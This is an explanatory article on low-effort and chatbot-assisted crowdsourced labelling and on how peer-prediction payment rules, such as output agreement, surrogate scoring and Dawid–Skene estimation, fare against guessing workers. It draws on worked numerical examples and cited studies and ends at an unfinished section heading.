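# Low-effort workers in crowdsourced labelling and how peer-prediction payments respond to them

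## What is low-effort labelling, and why is it hard to deter?

Crowdsourced labelling splits a large job of judgement into small tasks, such as sorting photographs or choosing the better of two chatbot replies, and pays many people to do them, usually over the internet. The requester, the person or firm that buys the labels and sets the pay, often turns to a crowd because nobody yet knows the right answers. Without those answers, the requester cannot easily tell careful work from guesswork. Low-effort labelling is any way of answering that skips the judgement the requester is paying for. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules from game theory, designed to make low effort unprofitable by scoring each worker against other workers instead of an answer key.

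In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a September article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Cox relied on internal documents and three anonymous contractors, two of whom said people had been dismissed for this. The contractors worked for AI-training companies that supply OpenAI with labour. One of these companies, Mercor, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. One contractor admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The number of dismissals is unclear. One source gave an impression of "tons" in a group of thousands.

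Other contractors caught these workers by reading their submissions. They looked for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and suspiciously quick work. According to one internal document, they were supposed to judge the overall pattern, withhold their reasons from the suspected worker, and avoid automatic AI detectors because they were unreliable. Apart from speed, these signs exist only in written text, so reviewers can't use them to check a worker who only clicks "A" or "B".

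A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described two other habits to Cox: choosing between outputs at random and choosing the worst one on purpose. Choosing at random takes no attention, but reliably picking the worst output takes some, so it is sabotage more than low effort.

A low-effort worker may answer at random, give every task the same label (usually the most common one), or copy a chatbot. Many workers presumably do these things only some of the time. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call it a "naive strategy" when a worker reports an honest judgement on some tasks and noise or chatbot output on the rest. They regard this as more natural on crowdsourcing platforms than elaborate schemes in which a worker does a task properly and then blends the result with a chatbot's answer. The chatbot's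 answer, which they call a "cheap signal", takes almost no effort to get, and several workers can share it.

### How common is it?

Guessing and repeating one label are old problems, but few datasets keep the answers of workers who do it. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two, both from 2023, that had several answers per question and still included the answers of known spammers. In one, a set of judgements about harmful language, 19 of 123 workers (15%) had failed the quality checks. In the other, a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for small online jobs, 40 of 207 (19%) had failed.

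Surprisingly, most of these workers gave answers with about the same spread as everyone else's. The minority who stood out gave nearly the same label throughout. Common filters look for workers who disagree with the crowd, and Fleisig and colleagues found that most of these filters did poorly at detecting simulated spammers who always chose the most frequent answer. The study's two datasets concern matters of opinion, where honest people disagree a lot, so filters may do better on tasks with a clear right answer.

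*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) used Mechanical Turk workers to label Reddit submissions. Manual inspection revealed several prolific workers who had not read the text and were labelling at random or by a fixed rule. The project removed anyone who matched the majority of the other seven labellers less than a quarter of the time. This filter catches workers who usually disagree with the majority, but where one label dominates, a worker who always gave that label would easily pass.

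Estimates of chatbot copying vary widely. A much-cited 2023 study put it at 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers, but on a text-summarising task, which is about the easiest kind to hand to a chatbot. The best current measurement is far lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 people to their work records on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Still, 68% of these people had used it this way at least once, and 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

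The 1% figure could be too high or too low. Everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly, which probably raises it, and the count includes any use that a study permitted. But about three quarters of the sample also used other chatbots, and the researchers did not have those records, which lowers the figure.

The choice of platform seems to matter a lot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025, with about fifty people on each. They flagged participants who pasted in outside text in a suspicious pattern or admitted to using AI, which came to 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also came from closely related internet addresses, so part of the 83.7% may reflect coordinated groups rather than individuals cheating independently. Neither figure contradicts the 1%,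 which is a share of submissions across every kind of study, while Xu and Malkin counted people on one survey with several written answers.

### Why penalties rarely bite

Workers who copy almost always get paid. In the Prolific records, researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. Sehgal and colleagues also confirmed 60 cases in which the instructions had explicitly prohibited AI and the researcher had decided whether to pay. The researchers paid in all 60 cases.

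Requesters who do notice chatbot use are tougher, but not uniformly. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Forty-four of those 100 had seen chatbot-written responses. Of these 44, seventeen rejected submissions, seven withheld payment and thirteen took no action. These results are consistent with near-universal approval on Prolific if most copying goes unnoticed. That seems likely, because about half of the assisted submissions there involved choices, ratings or other bounded answers, and Prolific's own detector screens only open-ended questions. Many requesters on Mechanical Turk also hesitate to reject work because workers can retaliate on review sites, so bad workers keep approval ratings of 98% or more, according to *Brexit Means Brexit*.

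Low effort can also take another form when one form is blocked. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for a separate group on Mechanical Turk, their estimate of chatbot use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were now low-quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open-ended question.

Poor labelling can reflect working conditions rather than laziness. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the labour union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those who worked to a time estimate felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Both organisations advocate for workers, and the sample is small, but the findings are relevant here because tight time limits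 make careful work harder and poor training makes it less accurate.

### Free-riding

Careful labelling takes the worker's time and attention on every task. The benefit, a slightly better dataset, goes to the requester and to whoever uses the labels later. Economists call it free-riding when someone leaves the demanding part of a joint project to others. Cox's fourth contractor reasoned this way, doubting that random choices made much difference when "hundreds of other people" were rating too.

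One worker's effort often makes little difference to the final label. Suppose eleven workers label the same photograph, each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the requester takes the majority answer. The majority is right 98.8% of the time. If one worker starts tossing a coin instead, the figure falls to 98.0%. The requester will hardly notice a loss of less than one percentage point, and the worker saves all the effort. But the other workers can reason the same way, and if all eleven toss coins, the majority answer is right only half the time.

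### A model of the worker's choice

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) give a simple model of this situation in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, and the later sections use it. There are many similar tasks. Each has a true answer, H or L, that the requester cannot see, and a share h of the tasks (the prior) have the answer H. Each worker does several tasks, and several workers answer each task.

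On each task the worker first decides whether to make an effort. Effort costs an amount c and produces a signal, the worker's private conclusion, which is right with probability p, the worker's accuracy. Accuracy is above 1/2 for any useful worker and may differ between workers, and the requester need not know it. Without effort, the cost is zero and the signal is right with probability 1/2. The worker then sends a report, which may differ from the signal.

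A worker's strategy specifies whether to make an effort and how to turn the signal into a report. Let x be the probability of reporting H after seeing H, and y the probability of reporting L after seeing L. Truthful reporting is x = y = 1, reporting the opposite is x = y = 0, and always reporting H is x = 1, y = 0. When the true answer is H, a worker who makes an effort reports H with probability px + (1 − p)(1 − y), because either the signal is right and the worker passes it on, or it is wrong and the worker reverses it. A worker with a mixed strategy chooses at random among simpler ones, for example by working on a random half of the tasks and guessing on the rest.

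Suppose a worker called Ana checks whether photographs are harmless (H) or objectionable (L). Suppose also that 80% of the photographs are harmless and that Ana is right 80% of the time when she looks.

| Ana's strategy | Chance she reports H if the truth is H | Chance she reports H if the truth is L | Share of answers right | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look and report truthfully | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | c |
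| Look and report the opposite | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | c |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Always report H | 1 | 1 | 80% | 0 |
| Look at a random half, report H on the rest | 0.9 | 0.6 | 80% | c/2 |

Three of the five strategies give the right answer equally often, and one of those three takes no effort. So a requester who knew Ana's share of right answers still could not tell whether she had looked. The middle columns show how the strategies differ. If Ana always reports H, her reports are the same for harmless and objectionable photographs, so the requester learns nothing about which are which. Any strategy that leaves the requester in this position is uninformative, and the coin toss is another example.

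Now add a second worker, Ben, and suppose the requester pays both workers a flat 20 cents per label. Whatever Ben does, Ana earns 20 cents minus c if she looks and 20 cents if she does not. Ben faces the same choice. In an equilibrium, no worker can gain by changing only their own strategy, and in every equilibrium under flat pay, neither worker looks. Raising the flat rate to 40 cents does not change this, because workers receive the extra money whether or not they look. The Prolific data do not suggest that better pay alone prevents copying. AI assistance was somewhat more common on better-paid studies, though pay was not randomly assigned.

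The requester could instead base Ana's pay on how her reports compare with those of a peer, Ben. Her best strategy then depends on his, so a single payment rule can have several equilibria, some with effort and some without.

Such a rule must first make effort worth its cost. Suppose the rule gives Ana a score, and the requester pays her β times that score. Looking is worthwhile only if β times the expected gain in score from looking exceeds c, her cost of effort. If looking costs her 5 cents' worth of trouble and raises her expected score by 0.1, β must be more than 50 cents. Dasgupta and Ghosh use this scaling to set the cost of effort aside in most of their analysis. Scaling fails if a guess is expected to score as well as an honest judgement, because no value of β can then make looking worthwhile.

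Once Ana has looked, reporting what she saw must also be her best option. Otherwise, she might see an objectionable photograph but report H because she expects that Ben will probably say H, given that most photographs are harmless.

Guessing must also pay less than honest work when everyone guesses together. This is a separate requirement because a rule can make truthful effort an equilibrium and still have another equilibrium in which all the workers say H and earn more without the effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that some earlier peer-prediction rules had this defect. The guarantee that later authors call informed truthfulness addresses it by requiring truthful effort to pay at least as much as any other behaviour, and strictly more than uninformative reporting.

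The rule has to do all this without the true answers and with only a few reports on each task, because the requester pays for each report. The requester could instead mix in gold tasks, whose answers are already known, but Dasgupta and Ghosh argue that checking enough of them to sustain effort wastes a great deal of work at scale.

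## When do pooled answers stay informative if every worker sometimes guesses?

Requesters usually buy several labels for each task and pool them. Occasional guessing adds noise to the pooled answers but cannot by itself make them uninformative. They still differ between tasks whose true answer is H and tasks whose true answer is L, as long as some answers took effort and nobody reports the opposite of what they saw. It is harder to turn that difference into correct labels or sensible pay.

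### How much one report reveals

With x and y again standing for Ana's chances of truthfully passing on a signal of H or L, her chances of reporting H are

Pr(report H | truth H) = px + (1 − p)(1 − y)

Pr(report H | truth L) = (1 − p)x + p(1 − y)

The informativeness index J is the top line minus the bottom line:

J = (2p − 1)x − (2p − 1)(1 − y) = (x + y − 1)(2p − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 measures how much Ana learned by looking, and x + y − 1 measures how much of that she passes on. If she is right 80% of the time and reports truthfully, J is 0.6. If she always reports H, then x = 1 and y = 0, so J is zero. If she does not look, her signal is right half the time, so 2p − 1 and J are both zero however she reports.

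Dasgupta and Ghosh show that every reporting strategy is a mixture of four strategies: truthful, reversed, always H and always L. The factor x + y − 1 equals the weight on truthful reporting minus the weight on reversed reporting. The two constant strategies add nothing to J.

Now let the requester pick one report at random from a crowd. Its chance of being H, for either true answer, is the average of the workers' chances, so the pool's J is the average of the workers' J. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, use the same averaging when they compare a worker with a random peer. If a share λ of the answers are truthful work by equally accurate workers, and the rest are uninformative, then

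J = λ(2p − 1)

J is positive whenever λ is. With p = 0.8 and only one answer in a hundred made with effort, J is 0.006.

Reversed answers, unlike guesses, have a negative J. If Ana reports truthfully with a J of 0.6, and an equally accurate Ben always reports the opposite of what he sees, his J is −0.6 and their average is zero. A lazy worker has no reason to do this, because reversing answers reliably requires looking at each item. Ben is therefore either sabotaging the job or has misread the instructions.

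### Why the majority can be wrong

The reports carry some information whenever J is not zero. If J is above zero, a report of H makes H more likely, and a report of L makes L more likely. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, prove that this holds exactly when the two error rates add up to less than 1, which is equivalent to J > 0. A crowd with J = −0.6 is as informative as one with J = 0.6, provided the requester knows to reverse its answers.

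In a large crowd, majority voting labels both kinds of task correctly only if more than half of the reports are H when the truth is H and fewer than half are H when the truth is L. A positive J guarantees only that H reports are more common when the truth is H than when it is L.

Suppose five workers label each photograph. Half of the photographs are harmless (H), and a worker who looks at a photograph labels it correctly 80% of the time. For each photograph, each worker decides independently whether to look.

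| What the workers do | H reports if truth is H | H reports if truth is L | Majority right on H tasks | Majority right on L tasks | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always look | 80% | 20% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Look half the time, otherwise toss a coin | 65% | 35% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Look half the time, otherwise say H | 90% | 60% | 99% | 32% | 65% |

J is 0.3 in both crowds that look half the time, yet the majority does much worse when the shirkers say H. Most reports on an objectionable photograph are then H, so the majority is usually wrong about it. Buying more labels makes this worse, and with 51 workers instead of five, the majority is right on only about 7% of objectionable photographs.

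The answers are still informative, because workers report H 90% of the time for harmless photographs and 60% of the time for objectionable ones. The requester can use this difference by requiring more than a bare majority. With five workers, labelling a photograph H only when at least four say H is right 79% of the time, slightly better than majority voting when guessers toss coins. With 51 workers, requiring more than 75% to say H is right about 99% of the time. Guessing the same answer every time adds a predictable bias that the requester can allow for, whereas tossing a coin adds randomness.

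If the shirkers always say H, a worker reports L on an L task with probability λp, so a large crowd's majority is reliably right on L tasks only if λp > 1/2. With p = 0.8, that means more than 62.5% of the answers must rest on effort. A well-placed threshold works for any λ above zero if the crowd is large enough, but to place it even roughly, the requester needs some estimate of the workers' error rates.

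All of this assumes that workers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Workers who copy the same chatbot make the same errors, so adding more of them helps much less.

### More than two labels

With n labels, a strategy can be written as a table with one row for each signal and one column for each report. Each entry is the probability of sending that report after that signal. A truthful worker's table has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020) call a strategy uninformed when all its rows are identical, because the report then does not depend on the signal.

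Suppose that everyone who looks has the same chances of confusing one label with another, and that looking distinguishes all the labels. The pooled answers then still distinguish all the labels if the crowd's average table has full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted combination of the others or, equivalently, that its determinant is not zero. For two labels, the determinant is x + y − 1, the same factor as before.

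If every answer is either truthful work or uninformative, the average table is

λI + (1 − λ)Q

where I is the truthful table and Q repeats a single row, the crowd's average guessing habits. Because the rows of Q are identical, guessing cannot create or cancel a difference between two rows. It only shrinks each difference by the factor λ. There are n − 1 independent differences, so the determinant is λ^(n−1), which is positive whenever λ is.

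Answers can be informative even when the determinant is small or zero. With ten labels and λ = 0.5, the determinant is about 0.002, but each difference between rows has only halved. Now suppose the labels are "harmless", "violent" and "sexual", and workers write "violent" for both kinds of objectionable photograph. Two rows are then identical, so the determinant is zero. The requester can still pick out the harmless photographs but cannot tell the other two kinds apart. The same happens if half of the crowd swaps "violent" and "sexual" while the other half reports truthfully.

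Even with full rank, the most common answer can be wrong. If 60% of all answers are "harmless" given out of habit, a large crowd will choose that label most often for almost every photograph.

### Part-time effort and full-time shirkers

Imagine two large crowds of workers who label photographs with 80% accuracy when they look at them. In the part-time crowd, each worker looks at a random half of the photographs and tosses a coin for the rest. In the divided crowd, half of the workers always look and the other half always toss a coin.

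In either crowd, a randomly chosen report is right 65% of the time, and two reports on the same photograph by randomly chosen workers agree 54.5% of the time. A requester who discards the workers' names therefore cannot tell the crowds apart, however many reports are collected.

The crowds differ clearly when each answer is linked to the worker who gave it. In the part-time crowd, every pair of workers agrees on 54.5% of photographs. In the divided crowd, two workers who look at the photographs agree on 68% of them, and every other pair agrees on 50%.

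Knowing who gave each answer can therefore improve the labels from the divided crowd. A majority of five random workers is right 76% of the time in both crowds. In the divided crowd, a requester who knew which workers always looked could count only their votes among the five and be right 84% of the time (tossing a coin to settle ties, or when none of the five had looked). For the next batch, the requester could hire only those workers and reach 94%. In the part-time crowd, everyone is equally reliable, so selecting workers would not improve the labels.

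*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) compares how many answers per task different methods need when the crowd contains spammers, who always answer at random, and "hammers", who are always right. If hammers make up a share q of the crowd, the number needed for majority voting grows as 1/q². The paper's own method, which estimates which workers are reliable, needs significantly fewer answers.

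The standard way to find reliable workers without an answer key is a model that Dawid and Skene developed in 1979 to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) reports that the model has been widely used in crowdsourcing ever since. It gives each worker a confusion matrix, a table of how likely each report is for each true answer, and assumes that workers' reports are independent once the true answer is fixed.

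If the requester knew these tables, combining the answers would be easy. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, set out the rule, which for two labels amounts to multiplying odds:

- A report of H from an honest worker with 80% accuracy multiplies the odds of H by 0.8/0.2 = 4.
- A report of H from a coin-tosser multiplies them by 0.5/0.5 = 1, so it changes nothing.
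- A report of H from someone who always says H multiplies them by 1/1 = 1, which also changes nothing.
- A report of H from an 80% accurate worker who reverses every answer multiplies them by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so it is evidence for L.

Suppose three workers who always say H report H, and two honest workers report L. The majority label is H. If half of the photographs are harmless, the Dawid–Skene rule gives odds of 16 to 1 in favour of L, because it weights reports by how informative they are, and reports from workers who always say H carry no information. For the same reason, *Dense Limit of the Dawid-Skene Model for Crowdsourcing* (2018) classes workers who are consistently wrong as hammers (informative workers).

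In practice, the requester knows neither the tables nor the true answers, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the two. It can start by treating the majority labels as correct and estimating each worker's table from them. It then uses the tables to recalculate how likely each label is to be correct, re-estimates the tables, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

When Dawid and Skene published their algorithm, nobody knew whether it would converge or whether the data determined a unique answer, as *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) points out. Later work proved that the answer is unique under suitable conditions, using statistics on how triples of workers answer the same tasks.

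The answers are still ambiguous in one way, because the data would look exactly the same if every worker reversed their answers and the two labels swapped names. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual ways to resolve this, such as assuming that the average worker is right at least half the time. This assumption is fairly safe for a crowd of people who either work or guess, but it could fail if many of them misread the instructions.

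The choice of model also affects whether low-effort workers can be detected. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) distinguishes a "one-coin" model, which has one accuracy figure per worker, from a "two-coin" model, which has a separate figure for each true label. When 80% of the photographs are harmless, a worker who always answers H has the same one-coin accuracy as an honest worker who is right 80% of the time. The two-coin model can separate them because the constant worker is right on every harmless photograph and wrong on all the others.

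But estimating the extra detail requires more data. With five labels, each worker's confusion matrix contains twenty unknown numbers, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that the number of answers required grows at least in proportion to the number of workers times the square of the number of labels. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) found that the full Dawid–Skene model tends to overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the data as if they were workers' real habits. The paper's alternative models reduce overfitting by sharing information between workers.

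*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) tested how well such methods withstand spam. It took ratings of search results from Yandex, a Russian search engine, and added as many as nine random ratings per result from invented annotators. Models that estimated each annotator's expertise withstood the spam significantly better than the mean, the median and the majority vote did. However, the invented annotators only guessed, so this was a divided crowd, where such methods have the greatest advantage.

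Dawid–Skene estimation measures how informative a worker's answers are, but low effort is only one possible reason for a low estimate. A worker who tries hard on every photograph but is right only 65% of the time has the same confusion matrix as one who tosses a coin on half of the photographs and is right 80% of the time on the rest.

The same limit applies to MACE, one of the methods that Fleisig and colleagues used to look for spammers. MACE estimates each worker's "competence", the probability of giving the true answer instead of answering from habit. With two labels, competence equals the worker's J, so it also mixes ability with effort.

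Agarwal and colleagues use confusion matrices to set pay. They group workers with similar matrices and learn how one group's answers relate to another's. In their example of students grading essays, an "A" from someone who gives only the top and bottom grades might count as agreeing with a "B" from an accurate grader. Estimating this for every pair of workers would take too much data, but using a small number of groups lost little accuracy in eight real datasets. They calculate the payment by comparing answers across several tasks.

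### Paying against an unreliable reference

Under surrogate scoring rules, the requester scores Ana against a random peer and corrects for how often such a peer is wrong, instead of working out which peers are reliable. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, adapted the idea from methods for training machine-learning systems on noisy labels.

Call the peer's report the reference. Let e1 be the chance that it says L when the truth is H, and e0 the chance that it says H when the truth is L. The reference's J is then 1 − e1 − e0. Let S(r, t) be the score that the requester would give report r if the truth t were known. The surrogate score R is

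R(r, reference H) = [(1 − e0) S(r, H) − e1 S(r, L)] / (1 − e1 − e0)

R(r, reference L) = [(1 − e1) S(r, L) − e0 S(r, H)] / (1 − e1 − e0)

Take the crowd that looks half the time and otherwise says H, so that e1 = 0.1, e0 = 0.6 and J = 0.3. Suppose the requester would like to give 1 point for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The formulas give these scores:

| | Peer reports H | Peer reports L |
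|---|---|---|
| Ana reports H | 1.33 | −2 |
| Ana reports L | −0.33 | 3 |

Agreeing on H earns much less than agreeing on L because peers report H so often. If the photograph is harmless and Ana reports H, her peer agrees 90% of the time, and her expected score is 0.9 × 1.33 − 0.1 × 2 = 1. If the photograph is objectionable and she reports H, her peer agrees 60% of the time, and her expected score is 0.6 × 1.33 − 0.4 × 2 = 0. In both cases, her average score is the same as it would have been if the requester had known the truth.

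This holds however often her peers shirk, provided J is not zero and the error rates are correct. J can be negative, because dividing by it then reverses the peers' answers. Ana can therefore decide how to report without guessing what the others are doing.

The underlying score S still has to reward workers for looking at the photographs. If 80% of the photographs are harmless, always saying H earns 0.8 points on average under the simple score above, the same as looking with 80% accuracy. Liu and Chen (2018) suggest dividing the points for a correct label by how common that label is. A correct H then earns 1/0.8 = 1.25 points and a correct L earns 1/0.2 = 5. Looking with 80% accuracy averages 1.6 points under this rule, compared with 1 for always saying H or tossing a coin.

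**Estimating the error rates.** The requester can estimate e1 and e0 from the reports alone by counting how often one, two and three random peers all say H on the same task:

m1 = h(1 − e1) + (1 − h)e0

m2 = h(1 − e1)² + (1 − h)e0²

m3 = h(1 − e1)³ + (1 − h)e0³

These are three equations in three unknowns: h, e1 and e0. If 80% of the photographs are harmless and peers behave as in the table, the requester will see m1 = 0.84, m2 = 0.72 and m3 = 0.6264. Solving the equations shows that peers say H 90% of the time for one true label and 60% of the time for the other. To tell which rate belongs to which label, the requester must know whether H or L is the more common true label. The method fails if the two are equally common. Liu and colleagues also prove that counting agreement among four or more peers adds no information.

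The method works whether every worker sometimes guesses or the crowd is split between workers who guess and workers who don't, because it needs only the error rates of an average peer. It assumes that each worker behaves the same way on all tasks, and it needs many tasks and many workers to be accurate.

If J is zero, the score formulas divide by zero. The estimation also fails, because solving the three equations requires dividing by m2 − m1², which equals h(1 − h)J². No other formula can fix this, since a random peer's report then carries no information about the truth.

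When J is small but not zero, the estimates become unreliable. In the example, m2 − m1² is 0.0144. If only 5% of the answers came from effort and the rest were H, the difference would be 0.000144, which is about as large as the random error expected from 10,000 tasks.

Pay also becomes more erratic as effort falls. For any given report, the two possible scores differ by 1/J points, which is 3.3 points when half of the answers reflect effort and 33 points when only 5% do, although the expected reward for a correct label is still 1 point. The increase in variance depends on how the shirkers answer. If they always say H, peers' reports become more predictable as effort falls, which offsets part of the effect. The variance then rises about twelvefold, from 1.5 to 17.5, and averaging out the noise takes about twelve times as many tasks. If they toss coins instead, it takes about a hundred times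 as many.

The rule therefore pays nothing when the reference appears uninformative, and Liu and Chen (2018) extend this to references that are close to uninformative. This avoids extreme payments, but if everyone else is guessing, Ana earns zero whether she looks or not, so she has no reason to look.

Liu and colleagues tested the surrogate scores on 14 existing datasets of forecasts and other judgements whose true answers were known. With two common measures of accuracy, the surrogate scores correlated above 0.8 with the true scores in 9 of the 14 datasets. The best competing method reached that level in at most 6. This is good evidence that the rule can measure accuracy without an answer key, at least with the 18 or more answers per question that these datasets had on average. It is little evidence about incentives, because nobody in the datasets had worked under this payment rule.

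### Using a classifier as the reference

The 2017 rule by Liu and Chen replaces the peer with a classifier, a program that learns to predict labels from features of the task, such as a photograph's pixels. To score Ana, the requester first estimates the other workers' error rates. For this, the requester must send a small share of the photographs to two workers and know what share of photographs are truly harmless. The requester then trains the classifier on the other workers' labels, using the same kind of correction as in surrogate scoring. In the simplest version, Ana gets a fixed payment if her label matches the classifier's prediction.

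The main advantage is lower cost, because most photographs need only one label. Training a separate classifier for every worker would be slow, so Liu and Chen propose splitting the crowd in two and scoring the workers in each half with a classifier trained on the other half's labels. The rule works only if the features help predict the true label. The best available classifier must be right more than half the time overall and do no worse than chance on either label.

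Guessing adds noise to the training labels, but the correction removes its effect if there are enough labels. The main term in the bound on the classifier's error is inversely proportional to J and to the square root of the number of labels. To reach the same bound, a crowd that looks at the items half the time needs about four times as many labels as one that always looks. The theory assumes that all workers have the same error rates and use the same strategy, so it covers a crowd in which everyone guesses equally often, but not one in which some make an effort and others don't.

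At J = 0 the correction again divides by zero, and the classifier has nothing to learn from. Liu and Chen switch to a backup rule that penalises Ana for agreeing with a random peer. If everyone always says L, Ana can then gain by saying H, so the crowd cannot settle on a constant answer. Their proof also covers biased coins, but not fair ones. When all of her peers toss fair coins, every report earns Ana the same expected score, so she has no reason to spend effort looking. Their model assumes that a worker who doesn't look observes a fair coin toss, so the backup rule does not stop a whole crowd from guessing.

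## Why does paying for agreement on a single task reward guessing?

Output agreement pays a worker whenever their report matches a peer's report on the same task. The requester needs only two labels per photograph, with no answer key or estimate of error rates. But two workers who label a photograph without looking at it can match more often than two who look.

Suppose again that 80% of the photographs are harmless (H) and that Ana and Ben are each right 80% of the time when they look. The requester pays each of them 20 cents per match, and looking costs each of them c.

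| Ana | Ben | Chance of a match | Ana's average gain per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks and reports truthfully | Looks and reports truthfully | 68% | 13.6 cents − c |
| Always says H | Looks and reports truthfully | 68% | 13.6 cents |
| Always says H | Always says H | 100% | 20 cents |

When Ana and Ben both work honestly, they match on 68% of photographs because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Ben says H on 68% of photographs, so Ana would match him just as often by always saying H without looking. If looking takes her any effort, honest work is not an equilibrium, and paying more per match does not change this.

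Output agreement does better when half of the photographs are harmless, because always saying H then matches an honest Ben only half the time. If a match pays 30 cents and Ana values the effort of looking at 5 cents, she gains 15.4 cents on average by looking and 15 cents by always saying H. Honest work is now an equilibrium, but if they both always say H, each earns 30 cents.

When one label is rare, even a worker who has looked at the photograph may not report what she saw. If 90% of the photographs are harmless and Ana sees an objectionable one, the chance that Ben will say L is only 38%, so she is more likely to match him by saying H. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller but expects the next buyer to have a good one.

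Output agreement has nevertheless worked well in practice. In the ESP Game, two online players see the same image and earn points when they type the same word, and the game has collected labels for over a hundred million images. In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen (2013) explain this success by showing that output agreement can elicit whatever is common knowledge among the players, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on.

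Two workers who are paid to agree may both give a wrong answer even when both know the right one. In Waggoner and Chen's example, the right answer is "star" in situation X (probability 40%) and "triangle" in situations Y (35%) and Z (25%). The first worker cannot tell Y from Z, and the second cannot tell X from Y. In Z, both know that the answer is "triangle". But the first worker thinks Y is more likely than Z, and in Y the second worker would say "star" because X is more likely than Y. The first worker therefore says "star", and the second, who can foresee this, says "star" too.

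### Scoring a forecast instead of a match

In Miller and colleagues' peer-prediction method, Ana only has to report what she saw. The requester turns her report into a forecast of Ben's report and pays her according to how good the forecast was, rather than for matching Ben.

To make the forecast, the requester must know how common each true answer is and how likely each signal is for each true answer. In the running example, if Ana reports H, the chance that Ben will say H is 76.5%. If she reports L, the chance is 50%, because an L signal leaves the photograph equally likely to be harmless or objectionable.

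The requester grades the forecast with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their highest expected score when they state what they really believe. One such rule is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

score = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²

Here the outcome is 1 if Ben says H and 0 if he says L. Someone who believes that the chance of H is q but forecasts f loses (q − f)² on average, so the honest forecast is best. Ana's possible scores are:

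| | Ben reports H | Ben reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reports H (forecast 76.5%) | 0.945 | 0.415 |
| Ana reports L (forecast 50%) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If Ben reports honestly, Ana expects to earn more by reporting honestly too. After seeing H, she expects a payment of 0.82 from reporting H and 0.75 from reporting L. After seeing L, she expects 0.75 from reporting L and 0.68 from reporting H.

Looking is also worthwhile if the points are valuable enough. She averages 0.798 points by working honestly and 0.775 by saying H every time, which is her best strategy without looking. If it would take 5 cents to make up for the effort of looking, a point must be worth more than $2.23. The requester can reduce the total payment by subtracting a fixed sum from every payment, without changing anyone's incentives.

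So honest work is an equilibrium here, although it was not under output agreement. But if Ana and Ben both always say H, each scores 0.945 on every photograph. At $2.23 a point, each earns 33 cents more per photograph than an honest worker, without the effort of looking. They earn more because a report of H produces a confident forecast that the peer will also say H, which is always correct if the peer says H every time but often wrong if the peer is honest.

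No scoring rule can fix this when two workers label one task with two possible labels. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues credit Jurca and Faltings with proving in 2005 that this setting always has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than the truth. Honesty is strictly the best reply to honesty only if matching the peer scores more than not matching, whichever label the peer gives. Honest workers sometimes fail to match, so their average is below the higher of the two matching scores. If both workers always give the label with that higher score, they receive it every time.

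Miller and colleagues recognised that workers might collude. They suggested choosing each worker's peer at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and calling in an outside expert. Random matching makes it harder for two friends to coordinate, but it doesn't help when every worker reports H.

They also showed how to balance the budget by charging each worker another worker's score, so the crowd as a whole cannot raise its pay by colluding. But guessing still saves workers the effort of looking, so a crowd of guessers is better off than an honest one.

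Another difficulty is how the requester gets this knowledge. Miller and colleagues propose estimating it from past ratings, but Witkowski and Parkes object in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* that this is circular. If people rated honestly without the payment rule, the requester did not need the rule, and if they rated dishonestly, their ratings are a poor basis for the estimate.

### Asking workers to predict the crowd

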